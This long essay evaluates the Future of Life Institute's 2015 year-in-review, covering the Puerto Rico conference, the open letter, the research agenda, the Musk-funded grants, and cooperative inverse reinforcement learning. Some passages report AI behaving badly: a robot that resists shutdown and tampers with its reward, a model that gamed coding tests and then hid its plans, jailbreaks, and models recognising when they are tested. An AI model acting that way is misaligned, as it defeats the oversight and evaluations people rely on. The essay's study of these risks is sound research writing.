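# The Future of Life Institute's review of 2015 and how its claims held up

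## What the 2015 review said, and who said it

*2015: An Amazing Year in Review*, by Ariel Conn (2015), is a newsletter post that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published on 31 December 2015. FLI is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Conn recounted the institute's first full calendar year and claimed that concern for keeping AI beneficial had gone mainstream that year, with FLI's help. Her account centres on a conference in Puerto Rico that January, an open letter that came out of it, and a programme of research grants that began with a $10 million gift from the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

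### The institute and its subject

FLI began in the home of Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, an excerpt from a Washington Post article by Joel Achenbach, 33 people met there in April 2014 to discuss technological threats to humanity's survival and decided to form an institute with no paid staff. Tegmark's co-founders were Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, and Victoria Krakovna, who later took a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind. FLI launched publicly at MIT on 24 May 2014, with the actor Alan Alda as moderator. Tegmark (2014) wrote in *FLI launch event @ MIT* that the panel covered AI, synthetic biology, personal genetics and the economic effects of automation.

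In *Making a Difference*, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 annual report, Tegmark described the team as "almost all volunteers working for free". The institute now has more than 35 full-time staff.

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, by accident or by pursuing the wrong goals. A system doesn't have to be very intelligent to cause an accident. Achenbach's example was the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones average down almost 1,000 points within minutes. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

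The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom combined alignment and superintelligence in a thought experiment that journalists repeated throughout 2015. Someone programs a machine to make paper clips. The machine becomes more capable but never develops human values, and it eventually turns everything on Earth, including people, into paper clips, without any malice. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised FLI and received one of its grants, said in The New York Times' *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence* (2015) that the program lacks "a background value structure", and that people are wrong to think only a conscious machine could be a threat. Adding a rule would not necessarily fix the program, because a machine can follow an instruction as written and still defeat its purpose. Bostrom imagined a machine ordered never to harm humans, which concludes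 that the surest way to comply is to prevent any humans from being born. Another machine, ordered to make people smile, puts electrodes in their facial muscles.

Bostrom made the full argument in *Superintelligence*, published in mid-2014. According to the Financial Times, the book caused a stir among academics and reached the New York Times bestseller list, and Bill Gates strongly recommended it. Some AI experts accused Bostrom of alarmism, arguing that the field was still several breakthroughs away from a machine that thinks at all.

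An op-ed had prepared the way for the book. The Independent published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014) on 1 May 2014. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek and Tegmark wrote it with Russell, using a Hollywood film about AI as the occasion. They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design. AI's short-term effects, they wrote, would depend on who controlled it, and its long-term effects on whether it could be controlled at all. They compared the general response to that of a civilisation that learns superior aliens will arrive in a few decades and replies that it will leave the lights on. They saw little serious research on the problem outside four nonprofits, including FLI, which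 launched publicly three weeks later.

According to Achenbach, Tegmark put the op-ed together, and Hawking's name drew attention to it. CNBC's headline was "Artificial intelligence could end mankind: Hawking." *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, December 2014) described the media as already "buzzing" over remarks by Musk and Hawking and over Bostrom's book. The Puerto Rico conference had not yet taken place, so FLI cannot have started the publicity there, though Tegmark's op-ed contributed to it.

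Research was much further behind. In *An Astounding Year* (July 2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another of the four nonprofits, estimated that fewer than five people had been working full-time on alignment a year earlier.

### The text and its claims

Conn's review is about 12,000 characters long and reads like a letter to supporters. Conn writes that the year "began with a bang", calls the signatories of the open letter "a veritable Who's Who of AI researchers", and ends by wishing the reader a happy new year.

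Conn began with the conference of 2–5 January, which brought together about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics. She then covered the open letter, the research priorities document it endorsed, Musk's gift, and the 37 teams that shared the first round of grants. After that she described the projects of the spring and summer: a meeting on biotechnology risks, a workshop at Google, an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and a letter from economists and business leaders on AI's effect on the economy. The longest part of the review is a diary of talks, dinners and panels, along with some early work on nuclear weapons and the launch of Metaculus, Aguirre's forecasting site. A long list of press appearances follows.

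She wrote only briefly about 2016, saying it could be "an even bigger year", with new challenges and opportunities, but she set no target for judging whether it was. Tegmark was more specific in the annual report. He wanted to expand the AI work, start a similar programme for biotechnology, reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war and scale up outreach.

Most of the review is a record of who spoke where. Five statements in it go further:

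- Before the conference, "relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety".
- By the end of the conference, "essentially everyone" there had signed the open letter.
- The conference achieved its goal, which was to find research directions that would increase AI's benefits and avoid its pitfalls.
- The beneficial AI movement went mainstream in 2015.
- FLI helped to make that happen.

Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. Comparing two lists of names would show whether the participants signed. It is much harder to establish how many researchers were "thinking about" safety, because MIRI's figure of fewer than five counts only full-time work on alignment, and a researcher can think about a problem for years without working on it.

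The claim about the goal was almost certain to hold up, because Conn gave the goal as identifying research directions and the participants produced a document listing them. The Future of Life Institute's annual report gives a more ambitious goal. It says the organisers wanted to bring more attention to the problems of advanced AI and "to galvanize the world's talent to solve them", which no document could achieve by itself. FLI published both versions after the event, and whether the conference succeeded depends on which one a reader uses to judge it.

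FLI used "beneficial AI" to mean AI that is safe and good for society, so the term covers economics, law and ethics as well as AI safety. A researcher who cared about unemployment and thought superintelligence was a fantasy could consistently belong to the beneficial AI movement. A movement this broad can go mainstream more easily than a narrower one, so its going mainstream implies less about alignment.

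### Who wrote it

FLI's page names Conn as the review's author, though people often credit it to Tegmark, who was FLI's president and its best-known voice. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016* (2016), a podcast looking back on that year, Conn introduced herself as the institute's Director of Media and Communications. The review fits that role. She wrote as "we" throughout, and the text is best read as the institute's public account of itself.

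Tegmark gave his verdict on 2015 in two other places. In his signed message in the annual report, he was "delighted to have helped the beneficial AI movement go mainstream in 2015", and he called FLI's grants the first global research programme aimed at keeping AI beneficial. He also wrote an essay, *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, dated 27 December 2015, for Edge, a website that puts one question a year to scientists and writers. Asked what recent news was most interesting and why it mattered, he answered that 2015 would "be remembered as the year when the beneficial AI movement went mainstream". As evidence he cited symposia and discussions at all the largest AI conferences, many millions of dollars in philanthropic funding, and "large numbers of AI-researchers" who had begun technical work on the problem.

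That last claim is stronger than anything in Conn's review because it concerns people doing research, not just signing or attending. FLI's own programme accounted for 37 teams, some working on law, economics or policy. So it is fair to hold Tegmark to his claims that the movement went mainstream and that FLI had a share in it, and to his "large numbers". The statements that few researchers had thought about safety before Puerto Rico and that nearly all the participants signed are Conn's and appear in neither of Tegmark's texts.

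### The Washington Post article

Conn opened the review by writing that The Washington Post had run a piece four days before the end of December that called 2015 "the year the beneficial AI movement went mainstream". The annual report repeats this.

Achenbach wrote the article. In the excerpt that The Week reprinted, the sentence closest to Conn's claim is about Bostrom, whose "underlying concerns about machine intelligence, unintended consequences, and potentially malevolent computers have gone mainstream." Achenbach's evidence was that nobody could attend a technology conference any more without hearing about AI anxiety. He was describing the spread of a worry, while Conn was describing the arrival of what FLI itself called the "beneficial AI movement."

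Achenbach also made qualifications that the review left out. He wrote that the way the worry had spread was "as much a story about media relations as it is about technological change", and he detected "perhaps a whiff of hysteria". He reported that most full-time AI researchers, with a few exceptions, thought the fears of Bostrom and Tegmark were premature, and often compared them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When he asked Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, about runaway machine intelligence, she said it "rarely comes up".

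Conn's wording is much closer to Tegmark's than to Achenbach's. The Edge essay has "the year when the beneficial AI movement went mainstream", which is her phrase with one extra word, and it is dated the day she says the Post article came out. FLI also posted a notice of the article that day. In that notice, *Who's In Control?*, Conn (2015) called the article "a balanced look at artificial intelligence" and mentioned its coverage of FLI's accomplishments, but didn't mention 2015 as a turning point. She probably confused the two pieces over the next four days and credited the Post with Tegmark's judgement. An excerpt cannot prove this, because Achenbach may have said something similar elsewhere in the article. Either way, his remarks about researchers make him a poor source for the claim.

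Others who looked back on the year agreed that AI fears had been everywhere but drew less cheerful conclusions. On 28 December the robotics site Robohub published a notice by its managing editor, Perlongo (2015), titled *Robot panic peaked in 2015*. Another contributor to Edge, discussing the same year's AI news, thought that "everyone is getting way ahead of himself or herself" and that the experts behind the stories were talking about a magic future version of the technology. Tegmark (2015) had himself disliked much of the coverage, and complained in *Let's Get Prepared!* that the media were calling the open letter "apocalyptic" within a day of its release. The review devotes a whole section to press attention of this kind, which is weak evidence that a sober research movement was succeeding.

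A year after the movement had supposedly gone mainstream, FLI staff described the change as unfinished. In the institute's podcast of December 2016, Krakovna said that Puerto Rico had helped to "kick-start" the process and that she looked forward to AI safety becoming more mainstream. Richard Mallah, who directed FLI's AI projects, welcomed the growing number of papers and professors. But he also discussed value alignment, the attempt to give machines human values, which is the problem that the paper-clip story illustrates. He said that work on it was "not something we see supported in mainstream AI research".

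### The wisdom race

Tegmark's optimism about 2015 rested on a larger argument in his Edge essay. He saw a race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. Power accelerates because technology that is twice as powerful can help to build technology twice as powerful again. People have traditionally gained wisdom by learning from mistakes. They invented fire and later fire extinguishers, cars and later seat belts. Wisdom could lag in those cases because the damage was limited and people had time to catch up.

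Tegmark argued that with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future strong AI, the first serious mistake might leave nobody able to learn from it, so wisdom has to come before the technology. He thought it tended to come late because of incentives, and borrowed from Tallinn the idea that humanity is stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone, although everyone would be better off if all changed together. The way out would need social science and institutions as well as technical research, and in particular "ever stronger incentives" for those who develop and control technology to put its beneficial use first.

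Tegmark's conclusion about 2015 was modest by comparison: wisdom, "the laggard", had "gained significant momentum". But if power keeps doubling, wisdom that grows by the same amount each year will keep falling further behind, even if that amount is larger than it used to be. Tegmark gave no unit for either quantity. He listed conferences, money and researchers, which are inputs to wisdom and don't establish whether any wisdom resulted, or whether the builders of AI came to face the stronger incentives he asked for. In the same week, Achenbach quoted a gloomier estimate from him, that nearly all the money and effort was still going into "growing the power of the tech".

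How much a head start matters also depends on how far away human-level AI is, and in 2015 nobody at FLI claimed to know that. In the podcast a year later, Aguirre said most people seemed to expect it in thirty or fifty years, which felt "kind of comfortable". If it were eight years away, he said, "I think we should be freaking out right now."

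## The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter, January 2015

FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI's annual report puts attendance at 79, which is probably right, since the caption to the group photograph in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) also names 79 people. In the annual report, FLI thanked Tallinn for having "single handedly funded" the meeting. CRASSH, a humanities centre at the University of Cambridge, described it as a "private conference" that FLI organised with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute Tallinn had co-founded.

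### The people in the room

The scientific committee's eleven members included Russell, Tegmark, senior researchers from Google and Microsoft, and all three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. The guests included Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. The participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) also include those of economists, philosophers, investors, Google's general counsel, and Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist who had predicted in 1993 that superhuman AI would end the human era. At least 19 of the people in the photograph worked for, or had helped found, one of four nonprofits already concerned with AI risk: FLI, CSER, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

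After a morning of overview talks, the programme had four half-day sessions. One was about jobs, one about how and when human-level AI might arrive, and one about law and ethics. The other, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", dealt with machines that rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves. Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke there, along with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. In the afternoons people broke into small groups on the beach.

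FLI admitted no journalists and applied a stricter version of the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets people repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it. Under FLI's version, nobody could share a talk or remark without the speaker's permission. Thirteen of the 17 speakers later released their slides; Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis did not. The rule may well have encouraged the candid discussion FLI wanted, but it also means there is no public record of the panels, where any disagreement would have come out.

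The January 2015 conference showed that some leading AI researchers were willing to discuss the risk of losing control of superintelligent machines with Bostrom. It does not show what share of the field agreed that the risk was worth discussing, because the organisers chose the guests, and researchers who thought the subject silly had little reason to spend the first weekend of the year on it.

The best-known account of the mood comes from Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who took over as its director that year. In *An Astounding Year*, a MIRI post from July 2015, he wrote that he had stepped off the plane expecting objections to the idea that superintelligence was a serious risk, but found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". His surprise is some evidence that the mood was unusual, since he was used to arguing the point. But nobody polled the participants before and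 after, so the talks may have persuaded them or they may have arrived partly persuaded. The consensus he described was also broad enough to allow disagreement about nearly all of the challenges.

### A letter that almost anyone could sign

Galef (2015) announced the open letter for FLI on 11 January, in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter has four paragraphs. The first two describe progress in AI and its possible benefits, which could include ending disease and poverty. The third makes the only recommendation, for more research to ensure that increasingly capable AI is robust and beneficial: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." In the fourth, the signatories say that this research is important and timely, and that people can start on it today.

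The signatories did not ask companies to slow down or governments to regulate or ban anything, and they named no sum of money or deadline. The letter does not mention superintelligence or extinction, and its only word for harm is "pitfalls".

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 signatories on the day of the announcement. Within days Gizmodo reported hundreds, including its own journalist, who told readers they could add their names. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* soon put the number above 1,000. When AI Magazine printed the letter later that year, under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), its editor counted nearly 7,000. The annual report gives more than 8,600, and the total has since passed 11,000. According to its signatories page, the Future of Life Institute (2016)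 checked email addresses, filtered out spam and duplicates, and had someone review the names. Those checks can confirm that a signature is genuine but not that the signatory knows anything about AI, and the growth after the first weeks mostly reflects publicity.

The early names matter more. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes 39 of the 79 people in the photograph in its list of prominent signatories. The other 40 may also have signed, since Tegmark is not on that list but CSER reported that he had signed. Conn's statement that "essentially everyone" at the meeting signed is therefore plausible. CSER's early total is consistent with it, but includes people who were not in Puerto Rico, such as Hawking.

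Several signatories ran AI companies or soon would. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind, and Suleyman later took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI. Dileep George and Scott Phoenix had founded Vicarious, a start-up aiming at human-like AI. Jensen Huang headed the chipmaker Nvidia. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, helped found OpenAI that December, and each later started a rival AI company. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and has since dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence, also signed, as did MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone.

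LeCun and Yudkowsky could both sign the letter because hardly anyone wants AI systems that don't do what people want. For the same reason, we can infer little about signatories' views from their signatures. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a tenth of a field fears losing control of AI, and that nine in ten of those people would sign, along with six in ten of everyone else. Only one signatory in seven would have the fear. A signature is weak evidence of the fear whenever worried and unworried people are about equally willing to sign.

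Readers brought their own concerns to what the letter left unsaid. CIO's article presented it as a response to AI "developing beyond human control". Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, highlighted the weapons questions in the attached research agenda. CRASSH's sympathetic account put human-level AI decades or possibly centuries away.

Frightening language doesn't necessarily put signatories off. In 2023 Hassabis also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence stating that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". It is far more alarming than the 2015 letter, but it doesn't commit a company to any specific action either. Asking the signatories to give something up, such as by accepting a delay, would have been a better test of what they believed.

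### The research agenda

The signatories also endorsed a longer paper that accompanied the letter. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divides the work into a short-term and a long-term part. The short-term part begins with economics, including which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and whether societies in which many people don't need to work can still flourish. It then covers law and ethics, including privacy, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving cars. The paper remarks that if those cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, manufacturers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes.

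The rest of the short-term part covers computer science and is divided into verification, validity, security and control. Russell and colleagues illustrated validity with a robot vacuum cleaner, an example that also works for the other three.

Verification means proving that a system satisfies certain formal properties, which answers the question "Did I build the system right?" The proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For the vacuum cleaner, φ might be that its sensor detects every drop in the floor, and ψ that it never falls down the stairs. Engineers had already verified some conventional software, including a complete operating-system kernel. Verifying a robot is harder because its designers know only part of the environment it will work in, and harder still if the robot keeps learning after they have finished the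 proof.

Validity means making sure that a system that meets its formal requirements doesn't behave in unwanted ways. The Institute's question for this is "Did I build the right system?" The proof about the stairs doesn't help if φ is false, for example because a glossy black floor confuses the sensor. The requirement itself can also be wrong. If the designers ask the robot to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. They should have asked for a clean floor. A proof can't reveal this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

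Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system. A burglar who hacked the vacuum cleaner could use it to map the house. Control means keeping meaningful human control once the system is running: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The owner needs to be able to stop the vacuum cleaner and change its instructions.

In the long-term part, Russell and colleagues applied the same headings to machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They did not claim that such machines were likely, but argued that a probability that isn't negligible is enough to justify a modest research budget, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. This argument justifies some spending, but not any particular amount.

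Suppose the household robot is far more capable. It might rewrite its own software, and its designers would want proof that the new version is as safe as the old one. This verification is difficult because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, certify the reliability of another system as powerful as itself. Validity becomes harder because nobody can write down everything a family wants. The robot might learn this by watching the family, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, but a robot that learns from rewards might also tamper with the signal that delivers them. Security now has to cover attacks by the robot itself, so Russell and colleagues proposed research on "containers" for systems that nobody has managed to make safe.

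The control problem changes most. A capable robot with the goal of cleaning has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't clean while it is off. This is true even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Researchers call a system corrigible if it doesn't resist when people shut it down or change its goals.

Using the same headings in both parts made the agenda easier to accept. An engineer could work on short-term verification and ignore the rest. The long-term part draws on a much smaller group of people and cites at least six technical reports from MIRI alone. Russell and colleagues noted that critics had still called their agenda "anti-AI", a description they rejected.

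### The agenda ten years later

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on a new set of priorities, published as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It keeps much of the 2015 agenda. The questions that define verification and validity are almost word for word the same, and corrigibility and containment are still open problems. The overlap is not independent confirmation of the 2015 agenda, because Russell and Tegmark both sat on the committee that prepared the first draft of the Singapore document.

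The Singapore group limited itself to technical research, so it dropped the economics and most of the law. Its largest addition is risk assessment, which covers testing systems for dangerous abilities. In an "uplift study", for example, testers measure how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than without it.

This kind of testing matters more because of how developers make large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. In 2015 Russell and colleagues hoped to verify AI systems built from separate components, and pointed to designs that keep the goals in their own module. A language model has no such module. Its developers train it on huge amounts of text and discover much of what it can do afterwards. Researchers found out only after one model's release that it gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code.

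Several topics in the 2025 agenda are therefore absent from the 2015 paper. They include "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and models that anyone can download and retrain. Researchers also study whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning it used, and what happens inside the network. Some of what looked hardest in 2015 has become easier. Russell and colleagues thought that encoding even a literal version of the law as a goal was far out of reach. A language model can now read the law and explain it sensibly, but that doesn't guarantee that it will obey the law.

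The 2015 paper anticipated some of the failures well. The Singapore group described a model that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. Like the vacuum cleaner in the 2015 example, it met the measure of success without doing the intended task. When the developer trained the model not to make such plans, it learned to hide them.

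A second meeting, in May 2026, produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It explicitly excludes self-driving cars, a standard example in 2015, as too specialised. The contributors added a fourth branch of research, on preparing society for failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also reported that some models can recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found this so often in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it could not treat its own tests as reliable evidence of alignment.

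The 2026 contributors wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. The 2015 letter asked only for research, which is a serious limitation. Tegmark had recognized this problem in his Edge essay, where he called for stronger incentives.

### Work on AI safety before 2015

Conn's claim that "relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety" before the conference is true if safety means alignment. Soares's figure of fewer than five people working on it full-time is roughly right but depends on a strict definition of who counts. MIRI had three researchers at the start of 2015 (MIRI 2016). At FHI, Daniel Dewey held a fellowship in machine superintelligence, and Stuart Armstrong worked partly on how to give human values to a machine. Counting both would already bring the total to five.

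If safety includes reliability, the claim is much weaker. Russell and colleagues cited work from 2006 and 2010 on verifying neural networks, and a large older literature on proving software correct. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni argued that society would reject autonomous agents "unless we have some credible means of making them safe".

The more speculative worries were even older. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965. In 2007 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that machines with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Russell had already proposed learning goals from behaviour in 1998.

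AAAI's president had convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008–09, with Selman and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz as co-chairs. Panel members reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Both chairs later joined the organising committee for Puerto Rico. Russell and colleagues called their agenda "a natural continuation" of such efforts.

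Soares predicted that some people would see the conference as "the birthplace of the field of AI alignment". In the same post he traced much of the momentum to earlier meetings, blogs and research, which fits the record better. FLI sometimes claimed too much credit for the conference. Its annual report lists an AAAI workshop on AI and ethics among the results, but the workshop took place only three weeks later, in late January 2015, so the organisers must have planned it before the conference. MIRI had also decided to enlarge its research team after seeing interest rise in 2014, though the number of people it could hire depended on how much money it raised.

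## Musk's $10 million and the first research grants, 2015 to 2018

Musk's gift became public on 15 January 2015, four days after the open letter. CSER (2015) reported that FLI would use the $10 million for a grants programme open to researchers anywhere. Most of the money would go to technical work on AI, and the rest to related research in fields such as economics, law and ethics.

Musk said he was giving the money because leading AI researchers had called safety important and he agreed with them. He may not have needed their letter to persuade him, since he was already an adviser to CSER, had endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and had spoken in Puerto Rico about an intelligence explosion. FLI's contribution is clearer in the grants programme that followed. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), nobody had previously offered a set of grants explicitly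 for mainstream academic work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, had a stake in the programme because it added $1,186,000.

### From 300 applications to 37 awards

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set aside $6 million of Musk's gift for the first round of grants. According to its 2015 annual report, 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, an average of $350,000 each, and 16 reviewers took part. Reviewers first chose which applicants could submit second-stage proposals. A panel then met in late June to pick the winners, which FLI announced on 1 July.

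Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, sat on the panel while advising Open Philanthropy. He argued for 11 proposals in the first stage. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) credits him with all four, saying they would probably have failed in the first stage without him.

FLI urged the finalists to ask for less money, telling them by email to expect a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and a higher rate still for $100,000 ones. Open Philanthropy thought that this pressure, along with long application forms and modest funds, may have led some strong teams to withdraw, and that the withdrawals might help explain why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. Only one of the 32 project titles mentions a deep network. This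 was a serious gap, because deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, is now the basis of the leading AI systems.

Musk's money came on the condition that FLI spread it evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. If every winner had wanted funding for only one year, FLI would have had nobody to give the remaining $4 million to. Open Philanthropy's contribution let FLI fund shorter projects, and its staff helped some applicants stretch their budgets over a longer period.

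The two organisations didn't always work together smoothly. Open Philanthropy read the proposals FLI had received and found significantly fewer strong ones than FLI had estimated. Open Philanthropy attributed the difference to FLI helping it judge the proposals while also asking it for money.

### Where the money went

| Type of award | Number | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4,756,023 | 71% |
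| Research centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |
| All awards | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

FLI has never published that total. Its July 2015 announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, gives the awards as "about $7 million", and its annual report gives $7.1 million. *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, its current page on the round, gives $6.5 million. The highest figure may reflect the budget, because Musk and Open Philanthropy together made $7.186 million available. The individual grant sums are only the amounts FLI's reviewers recommended, and FLI paid them out a year at a time.

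The average project received about $149,000. Bostrom's centre, a joint venture between FHI and CSER, received ten times as much. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* reports that two more awards went to FHI researchers. Another two went to MIRI. Nearly a third of the money therefore went to FHI, CSER and MIRI, which had all been worried about AI well before 2015.

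The other two-thirds went mostly to university researchers, whose standing in the field is among the better evidence that FLI reached mainstream AI researchers. Dietterich, AAAI's president, received $200,000 to study how a system can behave cautiously in situations its designers didn't anticipate. Manuela Veloso, a former president of AAAI, received the same amount for robots that explain their decisions. Francesca Rossi, who headed the field's main international conference, received $275,000 to build ethical principles into decisions that people and machines make together.

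By a rough count, 60% of the money went to technical projects, in line with the January announcement. The rest covered questions such as how to tax an economy run largely by machines. Fortune (2015) called the grants another of the "far-out projects" that Musk liked, and mentioned his plan to send passengers through tubes between San Francisco and Los Angeles.

### Christiano and the absent supervisor

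Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, received $50,000. In his proposal, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), he looked for a compromise between a machine that needs a person's approval for every decision and one that pursues a goal without supervision. His machine would do what a person, if asked, would have told it to do.

The essay *Human in the counterfactual loop* explains how this could work. A program that buys and sells shares, for example, would draw a random number before each trade and, with a probability of perhaps 0.001%, send the trade to a human supervisor along with the background she needs. She could take as long as she liked, because the program wouldn't wait for her answer. For every trade, including those it sends her, the program would predict what she would say if consulted and act on that prediction.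 It would learn from her actual answers and use them to test its predictions. A program that made ten million trades a day would need only about 100 answers a day.

The supervisor doesn't have to foresee every danger and write a rule against it. A program that follows the rule "buy anything that will be worth more tomorrow" could make an illegal purchase, but a program that predicts her judgement well will predict that she would object.

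The method is only as good as the predictions, and it repeats any mistakes the supervisor would make. It also leaves the control problem unsolved, because a capable system with a reason to escape supervision could still interfere with it. Christiano argued in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that his analysis applied almost directly to supervised learning, the ordinary method in which people label examples and a program learns to predict the labels.

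### Russell and the robot that has to ask

Russell's project on value alignment received $342,727, more than any other. It contributed to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper by Russell and three others that proposed a formal definition of the value alignment problem. The paper lists FLI as one of five funding sources, including DARPA, the US military's research agency, so FLI can claim only part of the credit.

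Inverse reinforcement learning, or learning what people want by watching them, has two flaws. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might conclude that coffee is good and start wanting some itself. Designers can fix that by giving the robot the permanent goal of satisfying the person. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the person acts as efficiently as possible. She would teach the robot more by slowing down and showing it where she keeps the spare beans.

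Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a game with two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ that represents what the human wants, and only she knows θ. The robot starts with a range of possible values for θ and narrows it by watching her. Both players benefit when she teaches and the robot learns, although the game's rules don't require them to do so.

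In their example, a human and a robot make paper clips and staples. Each paper clip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she will make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that expects this can infer only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she has no strong preference and makes 50 of each. Those are worth 50 to her, 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

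The same arithmetic shows when she should teach the robot. Two staples from her and 90 from the robot are worth 92(1 − θ), while a mixed pair followed by 50 of each is worth 51. She should make the mixed pair whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Someone ignoring the robot would make it only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning which parts of a map a person valued. They generated 500 sets of preferences and compared two kinds of demonstration. The efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching demonstrator also visited other good spots. Teaching worked better on all three of their measures, though no real people took part.

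This approach appeals to safety researchers because a robot that is unsure of its goal has a reason to accept correction, which helps it learn the goal. But the mathematics assumes one person who has fixed preferences and knows what they are. The best solution also requires the person and the robot to agree on a plan in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "clearly infeasible in reality".

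Solutions were also hard to compute. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. But the approach did not become dominant in the field. CHAI (2022), the Berkeley centre Russell leads, was still trying to win over researchers who worked with objectives that designers specify completely in advance.

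### Open Philanthropy's verdict

Open Philanthropy assessed the programme in April 2017, when the projects had been running for a year and a half. By FLI's count, they had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. These figures are generous. FLI's *2016 Making a Difference Annual Report* lists a technical report and a working paper among the publications, and says that the grants paid for only 15 of the workshops. Grantees had merely taken part in most of the others.

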